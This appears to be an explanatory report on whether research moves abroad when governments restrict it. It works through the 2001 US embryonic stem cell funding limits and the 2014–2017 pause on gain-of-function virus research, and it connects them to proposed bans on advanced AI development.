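# Does restricted research move abroad? Evidence from stem cells, pathogens, embryo editing and satellites, and what it means for AI

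## What does it mean for research to relocate, and how can it be measured?

When a government restricts a line of research, the work may stop or it may continue. Scientists can stay and use money that the rule does not cover, or move the project to a country with looser rules. Laboratories abroad that were never subject to the rule can also do more of the same work. Four cases are documented well enough to study: the 2001 US limits on funding for embryonic stem cell research, the 2014–2017 US pause in funding for risky pathogen experiments, national rules against editing the genes of human embryos, and the 1999 US export controls on satellites.

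The question arises for AI because proposals to license or halt AI research meet the objection that other countries would carry on. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has written rules. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the result as a permit system for work on advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The Free State Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, objected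 to licensing requirements in a different bill because it expected American products to fall behind those of nations without such costs. Even Carlsmith (2026), who wants governments to be able to slow AI down, worries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* about ceding ground unwisely to authoritarian regimes. People often summarize these objections as the claim that the research "would simply move abroad", which combines two predictions: that American researchers and firms would leave, and that foreign ones would overtake them while they stayed. The Free State Foundation made only the second prediction.

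### What each kind of rule leaves legal

A funding limit withholds public money from a line of research but leaves the research legal with other funding. Under the 2001 stem cell policy, for example, federal grants could pay for work on cell lines that already existed in August 2001 but not for making or studying newer ones, while private, state and local money remained unrestricted (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012, *Growing Stem Cells*). In practice, researchers who had federal money for approved lines and private money for others had to run two physically and organisationally separate laboratories, and to raise funds for the new staff, equipment and supplies this required.

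A temporary pause stops the work, or public funding for it, until a certain date or until some condition is met. The 2014 pathogen pause stopped only federal funding. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would stop development itself, whoever paid for it. Under either kind of pause, a scientist who expects the rule to end in two years may prefer waiting to emigrating.

A prohibition makes research illegal no matter who funds it, but most prohibitions cover less than the word suggests. Germany in the 2000s banned the creation of new embryonic stem cell lines but allowed research on existing ones, and countries with stricter laws generally still permitted work on stem cells from other sources. The AI bill would be among the broader prohibitions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, points out that nobody could develop,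 possess, fund or deploy a covered system. The maximum prison term would be 20 years.

An export control requires government permission to send goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. Research at home and sales to domestic customers stay legal. But the control restricts working with a partner abroad, which is a way around a funding limit. It also gives foreign customers a reason to look for a supplier who needs no American licence, so the pressure to move abroad comes partly from buyers.

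### Five responses, and which of them are arbitrage

Researchers, funders and rivals can respond to a restriction in five ways, often several at once:

- People move. A scientist takes a post in a country that permits the work, or a firm shifts its laboratory there.
- The work moves through foreign collaborators. The scientist stays put and a partner abroad does the restricted steps. Furman and colleagues describe American stem cell groups looking for a division of labour of this kind.
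- Other funders step in at home. Companies, philanthropists or state governments replace the missing money.
- Foreign rivals expand. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people in the field called American reluctance their chance to make a mark.
- Researchers change subject or stop. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, said of human embryonic stem cells: "I'm limiting my effort in this field."

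Only some of these are regulatory arbitrage. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman 2019) collects competing definitions of the term. Frank Partnoy, writing about financial derivatives, means transactions designed to cut costs or make profits from differences between laws. Victor Fleischer means exploiting a gap between the economic substance of a deal and its legal treatment. In these definitions, someone deliberately arranges an activity so that a more convenient law applies to it, while the activity itself stays much the same. Annelise Riles separates jurisdictional arbitrage, which uses differences between places, from categorical arbitrage, which uses differences between legal labels.

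Jurisdictional arbitrage is the kind that matters for research that might leave a country. It means placing an activity in the jurisdiction whose rules suit it best, in order to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. Emigrating to escape a rule counts, and so does handing the restricted steps to a foreign partner. Swapping a federal grant for a private one is closer to categorical arbitrage, because the same experiment gets a different legal label without crossing a border. A scientist who drops the subject has done roughly what the rule's supporters wanted. The growth of a rival laboratory in Seoul is not arbitrage of any kind, because that laboratory had no stricter rule to avoid.

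Jurisdictional arbitrage can also happen without relocation (the move of people, laboratories or firms). Before the European Union's data protection law took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Relocation, in turn, often has nothing to do with arbitrage. Scientists regularly move for salaries, spouses and better equipment, so a count of departures after a new rule will include people who left for other reasons.

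### The displacement rate

To ask how much of the restricted work turns up elsewhere, it helps to have a single number:

displacement rate = extra work elsewhere caused by the rule ÷ work lost at home because of the rule

Climate economists have used the same ratio for years, which they call carbon leakage. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. CEESE's *Carbon leakage*, a glossary page from a Brussels research centre, quotes a stricter wording from the International Energy Agency, which includes "as a result of" the policy in both halves of the fraction. The stricter wording is useful because it excludes growth abroad and decline at home that would have happened anyway.

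Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a rule the home country would publish 120 papers a year in some field and the rest of the world 60. With the rule, the home country publishes 80 and the rest of the world 70. The home country has lost 40 papers and the rest of the world has gained 10, so the displacement rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The world total falls from 180 to 150, so 30 fewer papers are published each year.

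At a rate of 0%, none of the work lost at home is replaced abroad. At 100%, all of it is, so the rule changes only where the work is done. Above 100%, the world ends up with more of the work than if the government had done nothing. This could happen if the rule provoked a foreign government into building a programme larger than the one it replaced. One climate model that the IPCC reviewed gave rates as high as 130%, on assumptions that included increasing returns to scale in heavy industry. The rate can also be negative, if laboratories abroad shrink because they depended on the restricted ones.

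The rate covers more than arbitrage, because it also includes foreign rivals' growth if the rule caused that growth. New funders at home reduce the denominator by shrinking the loss. The rate should therefore be reported with the size of the loss. If the home country loses four papers and the rest of the world gains four, the rate is 100% even though little has changed.

Someone who says that research would simply move abroad is forecasting a rate near 100%. Such forecasts deserve some suspicion. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 25 modelling studies, whose predicted leakage rates run from about −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Studies of what happened afterwards had mixed results. For instance, they found investment moving out of the European and Chinese trading schemes but disagreed about trade in goods. Research may well behave differently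 from cement and steel, but the climate literature is far larger than anything on research, and its models' predictions still vary this widely.

### Why before-and-after counts mislead

The 120 and 60 papers in the invented example are what home and the rest of the world would have published without the rule, so nobody could observe them. An observer has only the counts from before the rule to compare against. Suppose those were 100 papers a year at home and 50 in the rest of the world. After the rule, home publishes 80 and the rest of the world 70, so home seems to have lost 20 papers and the rest of the world to have gained 20, a displacement rate of 100%. The true rate is 25%, because home lost 40 papers relative to what it would have published, and the rest of the world gained 10. The simple comparison ignores the field's growth everywhere, so it understates home's loss and attributes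 to the rule foreign growth that would have happened anyway.

The standard correction is difference-in-differences. The analyst finds a similar field that the rule didn't cover, measures how much it changed over the same years, and subtracts that from the change in the restricted field. The numbers below are again invented.

| Papers per year (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
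| Restricted field, home | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Comparison field, home | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Restricted field, abroad | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Comparison field, abroad | 50 | 60 | +10 |

At home the effect of the rule is −20 − 20 = −40. Abroad it is 20 − 10 = +10. Dividing 10 by 40 gives back the 25%. (The two fields start at the same size here to keep the arithmetic easy. When they differ, analysts usually compare percentage changes.)

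Furman and colleagues did this for stem cells by counting, year by year, the later papers that cited each core paper from 1998 to 2000. They did the same for core papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that had its breakthrough at about the same time and was not covered by the 2001 rule. Their statistical model gives each paper its own baseline, adjusts for the calendar year and the paper's age, and estimates how much citations change when a policy variable switches from 0 to 1. The September 11 attacks and the spread of science to new countries affected both fields, so the comparison removes their influence to the extent that it was the same in both.

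The result then depends on the comparison field, which Furman and colleagues say should meet three conditions: the rule did not affect it, it resembled the restricted field beforehand, and its later path shows how the restricted field would have developed without the rule. They also want the rule to have been unexpected, since scientists who anticipate it will change their research early and distort the "before" figures. The first condition is easily violated. If a stem cell biologist responds to the rule by switching to RNA interference, the restricted field loses a paper and the comparison field gains one, so subtracting one change from the other counts the loss twice.

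Reporting a country's decline "relative to the rest of the world" can also mislead, because it combines losses at home with gains abroad. In the invented table, the relative decline is 50 papers: the 40 that home lost plus the 10 that others gained. A reader given only the total can't tell how much came from each. The change abroad is usually harder to measure. Furman and colleagues write that they could not identify the American rule's effect on output in any individual foreign country.

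Careful studies of the same rule can reach different results. Vakili and colleagues also used RNA interference as a comparison, but they found no significant overall effect on American stem cell research, whereas Furman and colleagues had found a marked shortfall in the first years. The results differ partly because Vakili and colleagues counted papers over the whole decade, and an early dip is harder to see in a ten-year total. The lack of a baseline may also contribute. The field began in November 1998 and produced 42 papers in its first five years, so there were almost no earlier papers to compare against, and Vakili and colleagues compared national shares across fields. If the United States would otherwise have held an unusually large share because an American laboratory had opened the field, an ordinary share could hide a loss.

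### What the usual measures miss

Furman and colleagues put the delay between starting a project and publishing it at six months to a year, so a short pause could be over before it affected publication counts. Vakili and colleagues reasonably credited papers with authors in several countries to each country involved, but a project whose restricted half has moved to a partner in Israel then still counts as an American paper. Citation counts track work that builds on a field's founding papers and miss research that has a different starting point. They would also mislead if scientists changed whom they cited to escape a funder's notice, a possibility that Furman and colleagues raise. Neither publication counts nor citation counts include research that a company keeps secret.

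Surveys are faster, but they record intentions. It is easier to tell a pollster that one is thinking of leaving than to leave, which requires a new laboratory, a new grant system and perhaps a new job for a partner. Scientists who oppose a rule also have a reason to predict that researchers will leave. Gage's remark is good evidence of how the 2001 policy felt to one researcher, but not of what he or anyone else did next.

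The usual measure for an industry such as satellites is market share, which depends on when firms book their revenue. Satellites take years to build, so a manufacturer that books the sale on delivery can report healthy revenue long after new orders have stopped, while one that books it in stages will show the decline sooner. Market share also changes when only foreign firms' sales change. If home firms sell 60 out of 100 satellites one year and 60 out of 120 the next, their share drops from 60% to 50%.

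## What happened to US embryonic stem cell research after federal money was limited in 2001?

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal grants could pay for research on human embryonic stem cells (hESC), but only on cell lines that already existed. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, so the cells from one embryo can supply many research groups for years. No federal grant had paid for hESC research before, so the rule opened a new source of money, but many stem cell scientists regarded it as a restriction. In 2001 they had reason to expect more funding, and how much work the United States lost depends on how much they would otherwise have received.

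### What federal money could pay for

In 1995 Congress passed the Dickey–Wicker Amendment, which bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and it has renewed the ban in every annual health spending bill since. Deriving a new human embryonic stem cell line destroys an embryo, so federal grants could not pay for that step. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human lines in 1998 with money from the biotechnology company Geron.

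It was less clear whether grants could pay for experiments on the cells afterwards. In 1999 the top lawyer at the Department of Health and Human Services concluded that they could if the cells were derived without federal money, reasoning that a stem cell is not an embryo. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, published guidelines on this basis in August 2000 and invited proposals, which it planned to review in March 2001. By then Bush had taken office, and his administration put the proposals on hold. His August 2001 rule ended the hold but limited funding to a fixed list of cell lines. Most of these had been contaminated by contact with mouse cells, which made them a poor basis for treatments.

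An American scientist who wanted to study a line from 2003 therefore needed private, state or local money. The scientist also had to pay for a separate laboratory, because the rule barred work on newer lines from using premises or equipment that federal money had paid for. Even if a donor was paying for the experiment, the scientist could not use a microscope bought on a federal grant.

President Barack Obama ended the date limit on 9 March 2009. NIH issued new guidelines that July and approved the first additional lines in December. The Dickey–Wicker ban has stayed in force, so somebody else still has to pay for deriving a line before NIH will fund work on it.

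### The shortfall and the recovery

Furman and colleagues counted citations to 16 hESC papers that NIH had listed as seminal in June 2001, two months before the rule. For comparison, they counted citations to 51 papers on RNA interference, mostly from the same few years, taken from a list compiled by Ambion, a company that sells materials for that research. They classified each citing paper as US or non-US by its corresponding author's address.

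By this measure, American hESC research was 35–40% below the expected level after the rule. The gap was about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002–2003 and 29% in 2004–2007. In 2007 alone, American output was no longer statistically distinguishable from foreign output.

The 59% figure is a fall in the ratio of American to foreign output, measured against the trend in RNA interference research. It combines American losses with any foreign gains, and the displacement rate depends on the size of each. Before 2001, roughly equal numbers of American and foreign papers cited the hESC core, so suppose each group would have published 100 papers without the rule. The table shows three combinations of American losses and foreign gains that would each produce the 59% fall.

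| Extra foreign papers caused by the rule (supposed) | American papers lost | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 20 | 51 | 39% |
| 50 | 38 or 39 | about 130% |

The most careful estimate of the rule's effect is good evidence that the United States fell behind for a few years, but it is compatible with almost any share of the missing work having been done elsewhere.

The timing of the drop also makes it hard to attribute entirely to the rule. Most papers published in 2001 reported work begun before August, since a project takes at least six months to reach publication. Something earlier must therefore have caused most of that year's 51% gap. The most likely cause is the uncertainty that began with the disputed election of 2000 and continued while the new administration held back the NIH proposals. Furman and colleagues accept that uncertainty, rather than the policy itself,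 may have discouraged research in the early 2000s. If so, scientists were reacting to the prospect of a restriction, which could have been a complete ban on federal funding.

Two further comparison groups help show how firm the numbers are. Articles printed next to the hESC papers in the same journals gave results similar to those from RNA interference. Research on adult and animal stem cells gave a weaker result, with a clear American decline only in 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues distrust this last comparison because laboratories could easily switch from human embryonic cells to mouse ones. But large-scale switching would have made the hESC gap look bigger, and it was smaller. The American share of other stem cell work was also declining from 2003, which may mean that the country was falling behind in the whole field for reasons other than the rule, or that the politics discouraged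 stem cell research in general. Either way, the gap for 2004–2007 is less secure than the one for 2002–2003.

The recovery began in 2004, too early for state money to explain it, since the first state research grants came from New Jersey in December 2005. Private money is a more likely explanation. At the 25 leading American research universities, hESC output fell in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely. At other American institutions, it began falling in 2001 and had not fully recovered by 2007. Harvard, the clearest example of what a rich university could do, founded its Stem Cell Institute in 2004, gave out about $1.8 million in grants in 2005, and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Several of its professors kept a second laboratory for hESC work.

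Few places could copy Harvard, which itself needed about three years to raise the money and set up the duplicate facilities. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding for hESC research roughly matched public funding in the years after 2001, but the field was small, and NIH was spending only about $24 million a year on it in 2005. Donors would find it much harder to replace the federal budget for cancer research, which was $5.5 billion in 2008.

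### Why a second study found no loss

Vakili and colleagues counted papers instead of citations. They found 1,847 publications on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, 34% of which had an author based in the United States. The American share was also 34% for papers on RNA interference and about 30% for papers on other kinds of stem cells. They based their finding of no significant overall effect on the similarity of these shares.

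This conflicts less with the early dip than it seems to. The 42 papers from the field's first five years are only about 2% of the total, so the count is weak evidence about 2002.

The two studies do disagree about 2004–2007. If the United States would have had 34% of hESC papers, as it did in RNA interference, then a 29% fall in the ratio of American to foreign output would have reduced its share to about 27%. Vakili and colleagues should have detected a gap of that size over most of the decade. One reason they didn't may be that their count includes 2008 to 2010, after the recovery that Furman and colleagues describe. Another may be that citations to papers from before 2001 miss newer lines of hESC research, in which Americans may have done better. The treatment of international papers probably doesn't explain the difference. Vakili and colleagues credited a joint paper to every country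 involved, but when Furman and colleagues repeated their own analysis counting any paper with an American address as American, the results barely changed.

Most of this evidence is consistent with a delay of about three years followed by a recovery, though whether the recovery was complete is still disputed. The claim that the rule did lasting damage to American science depends on the less secure half of the citation results, while the claim that it had no effect depends on a count that includes very few papers from the years when the damage occurred.

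Vakili and colleagues have a stronger result about other countries. They grouped countries by whether law or prevailing norms constrained hESC research, then compared each country's share of hESC papers with its share of papers in the two neighbouring fields.

| Share of world papers | hESC | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| United Kingdom (flexible) | 8% | 6% | 6% |
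| Israel (flexible) | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Singapore (flexible) | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| China (flexible) | 6% | 11% | 13% |
| Germany (constrained) | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Japan (constrained) | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| All flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| All constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

(Shares are for papers from about 1999 to 2010, as reported by Vakili and colleagues.)

The ten constrained countries had 28% of the papers on other stem cells but only 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells. Germany and Japan were strong in related fields over the same years, so general weakness in biology can't explain the difference. Constraints that applied regardless of who funded the research seem to have suppressed it much more than the American limit on federal money did.

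These results call for caution because Vakili and colleagues had to use judgement in classifying countries that changed their rules during the decade, and a country that restricts hESC research may also have fewer scientists who want to do it. Flexible rules were also not enough on their own to attract the work. China had such rules and a large, growing stem cell effort, yet its share of hESC papers was only about half its share of other stem cell papers. Israel and Singapore, whose shares of hESC papers were four times their shares in the other fields, also had people who had worked on hESCs from the beginning or close to it.

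The high Israeli figure also does not show that Israel took over work that Germany gave up, because Israel's share rises automatically whenever Germany publishes less.

### Work that moved through foreign partners

The best evidence on displacement concerns derivation, the making of new stem cell lines. Federal grants could not have paid for this step even without Bush's rule. But from August 2001, an American group that derived a line with private money could no longer pass it to colleagues who depended on federal grants, so it had less reason to make one.

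*Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014), as summarised by Vakili and colleagues, looked at derivation separately. American output in derivation fell by about 6% relative to American hESC research as a whole. Countries with flexible rules did better in derivation than in the rest of the field, and their advantage was largest in 2002–2005, when their share of derivation papers was 17.8% higher than their share of all hESC papers. American scientists also collaborated with scientists in these countries more on derivation than on other topics.

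This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the restricted step, derivation, had moved abroad while the rest of the work stayed. But derivation accounted for less than 10% of hESC papers, so a 6% relative decline in it would hardly show up in a national total. A country can also do a great deal of hESC research without making many lines of its own, because an established line can supply laboratories for years.

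Collaboration in the field as a whole is harder to interpret. Almost 30% of American hESC papers had a foreign co-author. From 2002 to 2010, American hESC scientists worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the two neighbouring fields. Vakili and colleagues suggest that such partnerships offered a hedge against the US rule, but the pattern may simply reflect where hESC papers were produced. In their data, flexible countries produced about five times as many hESC papers as constrained countries (54% against 11%), and about one and a half times as many in the other fields. Americans who chose foreign partners at random from the hESC literature would therefore have worked mostly with people in flexible countries. German scientists also risked prosecution at home for joining some stem cell projects abroad, which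 probably discouraged collaboration.

The change over time is more persuasive. Furman and colleagues found that papers with only American authors fell further behind after 2001 than papers with both American and foreign authors. The mixed papers declined in 2001 and were unaffected afterwards. So foreign partners probably helped American groups carry on. But some of these partnerships were older than the rule. Thomson's original 1998 paper had an Israeli co-author, his longtime collaborator Joseph Itskovitz-Eldor. A group like theirs could do more of the restricted work in Israel without finding a new partner. A scientist who started looking for a partner after August 2001 would have found only a handful of experienced laboratories in the world, most with smaller budgets than American ones.

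### How many scientists left

People who warned of a brain drain in 2001 usually had Roger Pedersen in mind. Pedersen, a leading hESC researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, moved that year to the University of Cambridge. Britain let researchers derive new lines and was willing to fund the work publicly. His move fits the definition of jurisdictional arbitrage as well as any in the literature. But he announced it in July, some weeks before the Bush decision that people usually blame, so he was reacting either to the freeze on NIH proposals or to what he expected to happen.

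In a survey Aaron Levine published in 2012, hESC researchers said they would prefer to relocate to American states they regarded as less restrictive, and their rankings of states tended to follow each state's stance on the research. These preferences don't show how many researchers were planning to leave.

Records of actual moves are more informative. Scientists list their institution on each paper, so moves between cities can be traced in MEDLINE, a database of more than 26 million biomedical publications. From 1998 to 2002, American human embryonic stem cell (hESC) scientists who moved to another city were no more likely to go abroad than other life scientists who moved. The share of hESC movers who went abroad jumped in 2003, fell back almost at once, and was below the share for other life scientists after 2005. The jump was not statistically significant relative to other life scientists,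 but it also appears in a comparison with scientists who worked on non-embryonic stem cells.

There may therefore have been a small wave of departures about two years after the rule. Few hESC scientists moved in any one year, and the method dates a move only roughly, from papers published in the two years before and after it. A few people going to Cambridge or Singapore would be hard to distinguish from chance. An exodus would have shown up in the data, and there is no sign of one.

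Pedersen was therefore not typical, but his departure mattered more than a single move usually would, because few laboratories in 2001 knew how to isolate these cells and keep them alive. In a field that small, losing one leading scientist can noticeably reduce a country's expertise, even if almost everyone else stays.

### California's $3 billion

In November 2004 Californians approved Proposition 71, which authorised the state to borrow nearly $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. This averaged about $300 million a year, more than ten times what NIH was spending on hESC research in 2005. The California money could also fund research on other kinds of stem cells, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the state had clearly promised more than the federal government was providing. Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York set up smaller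 programmes.

Lawsuits against the proposition kept California from paying out research money until 2006, but scientists began to move before then. Among hESC scientists outside California who changed cities, the share who chose California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then returned to about 7%, the usual level for life scientists. Those already in California also became less likely to leave. Moves to California were rare when moves abroad were more common, and the pattern reversed after the vote. This suggests that some people who would have considered Britain chose California instead, although the numbers are again small.

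The effect on publications came later. Vakili and colleagues divided the states into those that began funding in 2005–2006, those that began in 2007–2008, and those that never did. Output followed similar trends in all three groups until about 2007. Then it rose steeply in the early-funding states and declined in the states without a programme, while Maryland and New York fell behind at first and recovered once their money arrived. California ended up with 30% of American hESC papers and Massachusetts with 12%. States with strong universities were more likely to fund the research, which could explain a steady lead, but it less plausibly explains why the groups followed similar trends for years and diverged when the grants began.

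It is unclear how much of the gap in federal funding this money filled. Vakili and colleagues cite $250 million in state support for 2007, but Furman and colleagues report that only a limited fraction of the approved money had reached researchers as grants by then. The $250 million may therefore be closer to what states had committed than to what laboratories had spent. This evidence from 2007 doesn't help explain the recovery in 2004. State money probably did more to keep the field growing after 2006 and to determine where in the country it grew.

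Other states passed laws restricting the research, including Louisiana, which banned any use of embryos for research, and South Dakota, Kansas and Nebraska. None of these was a major centre for the field. A biologist in Louisiana who wanted to work on hESC could move to California without a visa and keep applying to the same federal agency to fund their other work. This was possible because the 2001 rule limited only federal funding, so states could still pay for the research themselves. Under a federal ban, anyone determined to continue would have had to leave the country or find a partner abroad.

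Voters passed Proposition 71 largely because the federal government had declined to pay, and the resulting programme was bigger than the federal one it was meant to replace. NIH's own spending on hESC research had also grown, to $88 million by 2008. By the end of the decade, American stem cell scientists may have had more money in total than they would have had without the fight over the rule, though nobody has measured this. Any gain would not have reached scientists outside the funding states and the richest universities.

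### The 2026 pause

The United States has recently moved partway back towards a fixed list of lines. On 23 January 2026, NIH stopped reviewing new hESC lines for its registry, which lists the lines that its grants can support (NIH, 2026). Scientists can still use the 503 lines already approved, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to diseases. NIH also asked for public comments on whether other methods could reduce the need for embryonic cells. The main candidate is the induced pluripotent stem cell, an adult cell reprogrammed to behave much like an embryonic one. In the press release (NIH, 2026), the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., spoke of moving beyond "practices becoming obsolete".

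The restriction is structured like the 2001 rule, but the immediate loss is likely to be much smaller. NIH had approved no new line since December 2023, and submissions were already declining. Its spending on hESC research had been roughly flat since 2019, while its spending on reprogrammed cells was rising. Scientists who want to avoid the restriction can also switch to reprogrammed cells instead of moving abroad, which was not possible in 2001 because nobody had yet reprogrammed an adult cell. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) objects that reprogrammed cells are not a full replacement, because researchers still need embryonic cells as a benchmark for them. It also points out that nearly half of the world's clinical trials of hESC-based treatments were in the United States in late 2024, so a harsher policy would put more research at risk of moving than Bush's did.

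The government could go further than the pause. When NIH announced it, the agency also said it would no longer support research using fetal tissue from elective abortions. Members of Congress have urged President Trump to end federal funding for hESC research. The ISSCR replied that ending funding would not save a single embryo, since federally funded scientists work on lines that others derived long ago.

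According to Randolph (2026), in *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*, the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology used the comment period, which closed on 24 April, to ask NIH to lift the pause, and so did the ISSCR. In June, NIH's registry page still carried the pause notice, and in mid-November the ISSCR's news page listed no decision.

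## Did risky pathogen research move abroad when US funding was paused in 2014?

Virologists who study how dangerous viruses might become worse depended more on federal funding than American stem cell scientists, who could turn to donors, rich universities and eventually state governments when they lost access to federal grants. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), the virologist Michael Imperiale estimated that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the most worrying experiments of this kind. A handful are in the United States, where NIH has historically paid for them. A pause in federal funding therefore threatened most of the American work, even though the research stayed legal.

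### What the pause stopped

In this section, gain-of-function research means experiments expected to make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The term can also mean any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most of that work is routine. The public argument about the riskier experiments began in 2011, when Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's in the Netherlands, both with NIH money, produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that in January 2012 the two scientists and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days, and ended up waiting about a year. They made this promise as individuals, so moving abroad would not have released them from it.

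In 2014, federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with a deadly one. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they raised doubts about whether even the best laboratories could contain one. On 17 October, the White House announced a pause on new federal funding for certain experiments until the government had adopted a policy on them.

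The pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The U.S. Government (2014) said it chose these viruses because they cause serious disease and could start a pandemic. Computer modelling, flu surveillance and most studies of natural viruses could continue.

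The pause bound scientists to different degrees depending on how they were funded. Agencies ordered their contractors to stop. They asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily, although those scientists could expect no new money for the work. Officials also encouraged researchers with private or other non-federal funding to stop but could not compel them, according to Shea (2014), *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, a briefing for Congress.

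NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause, at 14 or more institutions, while its infectious disease institute alone had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year. The number of paused projects later rose to 21. Ten of these eventually received exemptions, NIH director Francis Collins told reporters, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The head of the funding agency could grant an exemption only after finding that the research was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. The pause therefore held up about 11 projects for its full length, plus any that scientists decided not to propose.

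Officials expected their review to take 12 months, but the pause lasted three years and two months. By the time that estimate was clearly wrong, virologists who might have emigrated had already waited through much of the pause.

### Case-by-case review

NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017 with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Its parent department, Health and Human Services, began reviewing risky proposals one at a time under a new framework. A proposal needed review if scientists could reasonably expect it to create a pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. The framework did not list specific viruses. Reviewers considered eight criteria, including whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether the potential benefits justified the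 risks, and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. Like the pause, the framework applied only to federally funded research.

By Epstein's count, the department reviewed just four proposals in about seven years. It approved two that the pause had frozen, after changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. It funded only the less dangerous parts of the third and rejected the fourth in 2024.

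The low number surprised people who had helped to write the policy. It also fits poorly with a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein suggests that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the review missed most of the relevant work. If the review missed it, many scientists could continue their work in the US without review and had no need to go abroad.

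The third proposal came from Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University, who wanted to know how close a strain of bird flu was to spreading easily among people. Benjamin Mueller and Sheryl Gay Stolberg reported what happened to it in a 2023 New York Times article, reprinted in the NZ Herald. Sutton said the review committee was satisfied in February 2020, apart from a few clarifications. That summer an NIH official told him by phone that the agency would not fund the ferret experiments, and mentioned the controversy about such work in the news. The NIH itself said the proposal needed further reviews and had arrived near the end of the financial year. In 2021 the agency funded a safer version, which Sutton considered less informative. He has since stopped proposing gain-of-function experiments.

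### Looking for work that moved

No published study seems to have measured how much research the pause displaced, and the small numbers would make a reliable estimate difficult. If the United States lost 11 projects, the displacement rate would be 27% if foreign laboratories took on three extra projects because of the pause, and 73% if they took on eight. Either increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation.

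The broadest count of publications doesn't help much. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, used machine learning to find about 7,000 papers in which scientists had made pathogens stronger or weaker. Authors at American institutions contributed to about 53% of them and authors at Chinese institutions to about 21%. But these shares are totals for 2000 to mid-2022, so they don't show whether the American share fell after 2014. The count also covers all pathogens, and nearly twice as many of the studies weakened a pathogen as strengthened one. Even in yearly figures, 11 projects would barely change the shares in a field defined this broadly.

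Fouchier's case is more informative because his laboratory was already in the Netherlands. The pause still held up his proposals, approved before October 2014, to study two types of bird flu. When the pause ended, he said he hoped to resubmit them. He may have done other work with European money in the meantime, but being outside the United States did not help him do these experiments without American funding.

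Scientists have more often predicted that research would move abroad than described it moving. In November 2014, Shea listed such a move as one possible result of the pause, along with delays and researchers leaving the field. Ten years later, in Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*, the virologist Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina worried that restrictions could shift research to countries with looser rules. Some scientists told Mueller and Stolberg that this was already happening, but their article does not identify a laboratory or project that had moved.

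First-hand accounts mostly describe delays and a retreat from sensitive experiments. Felicia Goodrum of the University of Arizona had colleagues who stopped work for up to six months while officials reviewed the risks. Nearly two dozen virologists described the retreat to Mueller and Stolberg, and Sutton said of his own work, "I stopped dreaming up those kinds of experiments." These accounts are mainly about the years after 2017, so they are better evidence about slow reviews and the politics of Covid-19 than about the pause itself.

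Research on ordinary gaps in NIH funding also suggests that people who lose their posts often leave science. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) follows the staff of laboratories whose single main NIH grant temporarily lapsed. The lapses pushed some people out of American jobs, and some of them left the country. But about 87% of those pushed out were also publishing less, so few seem to have simply continued their research elsewhere. Most of these laboratories did not work on dangerous viruses, and a leading virologist would have better offers from abroad than a typical graduate student.

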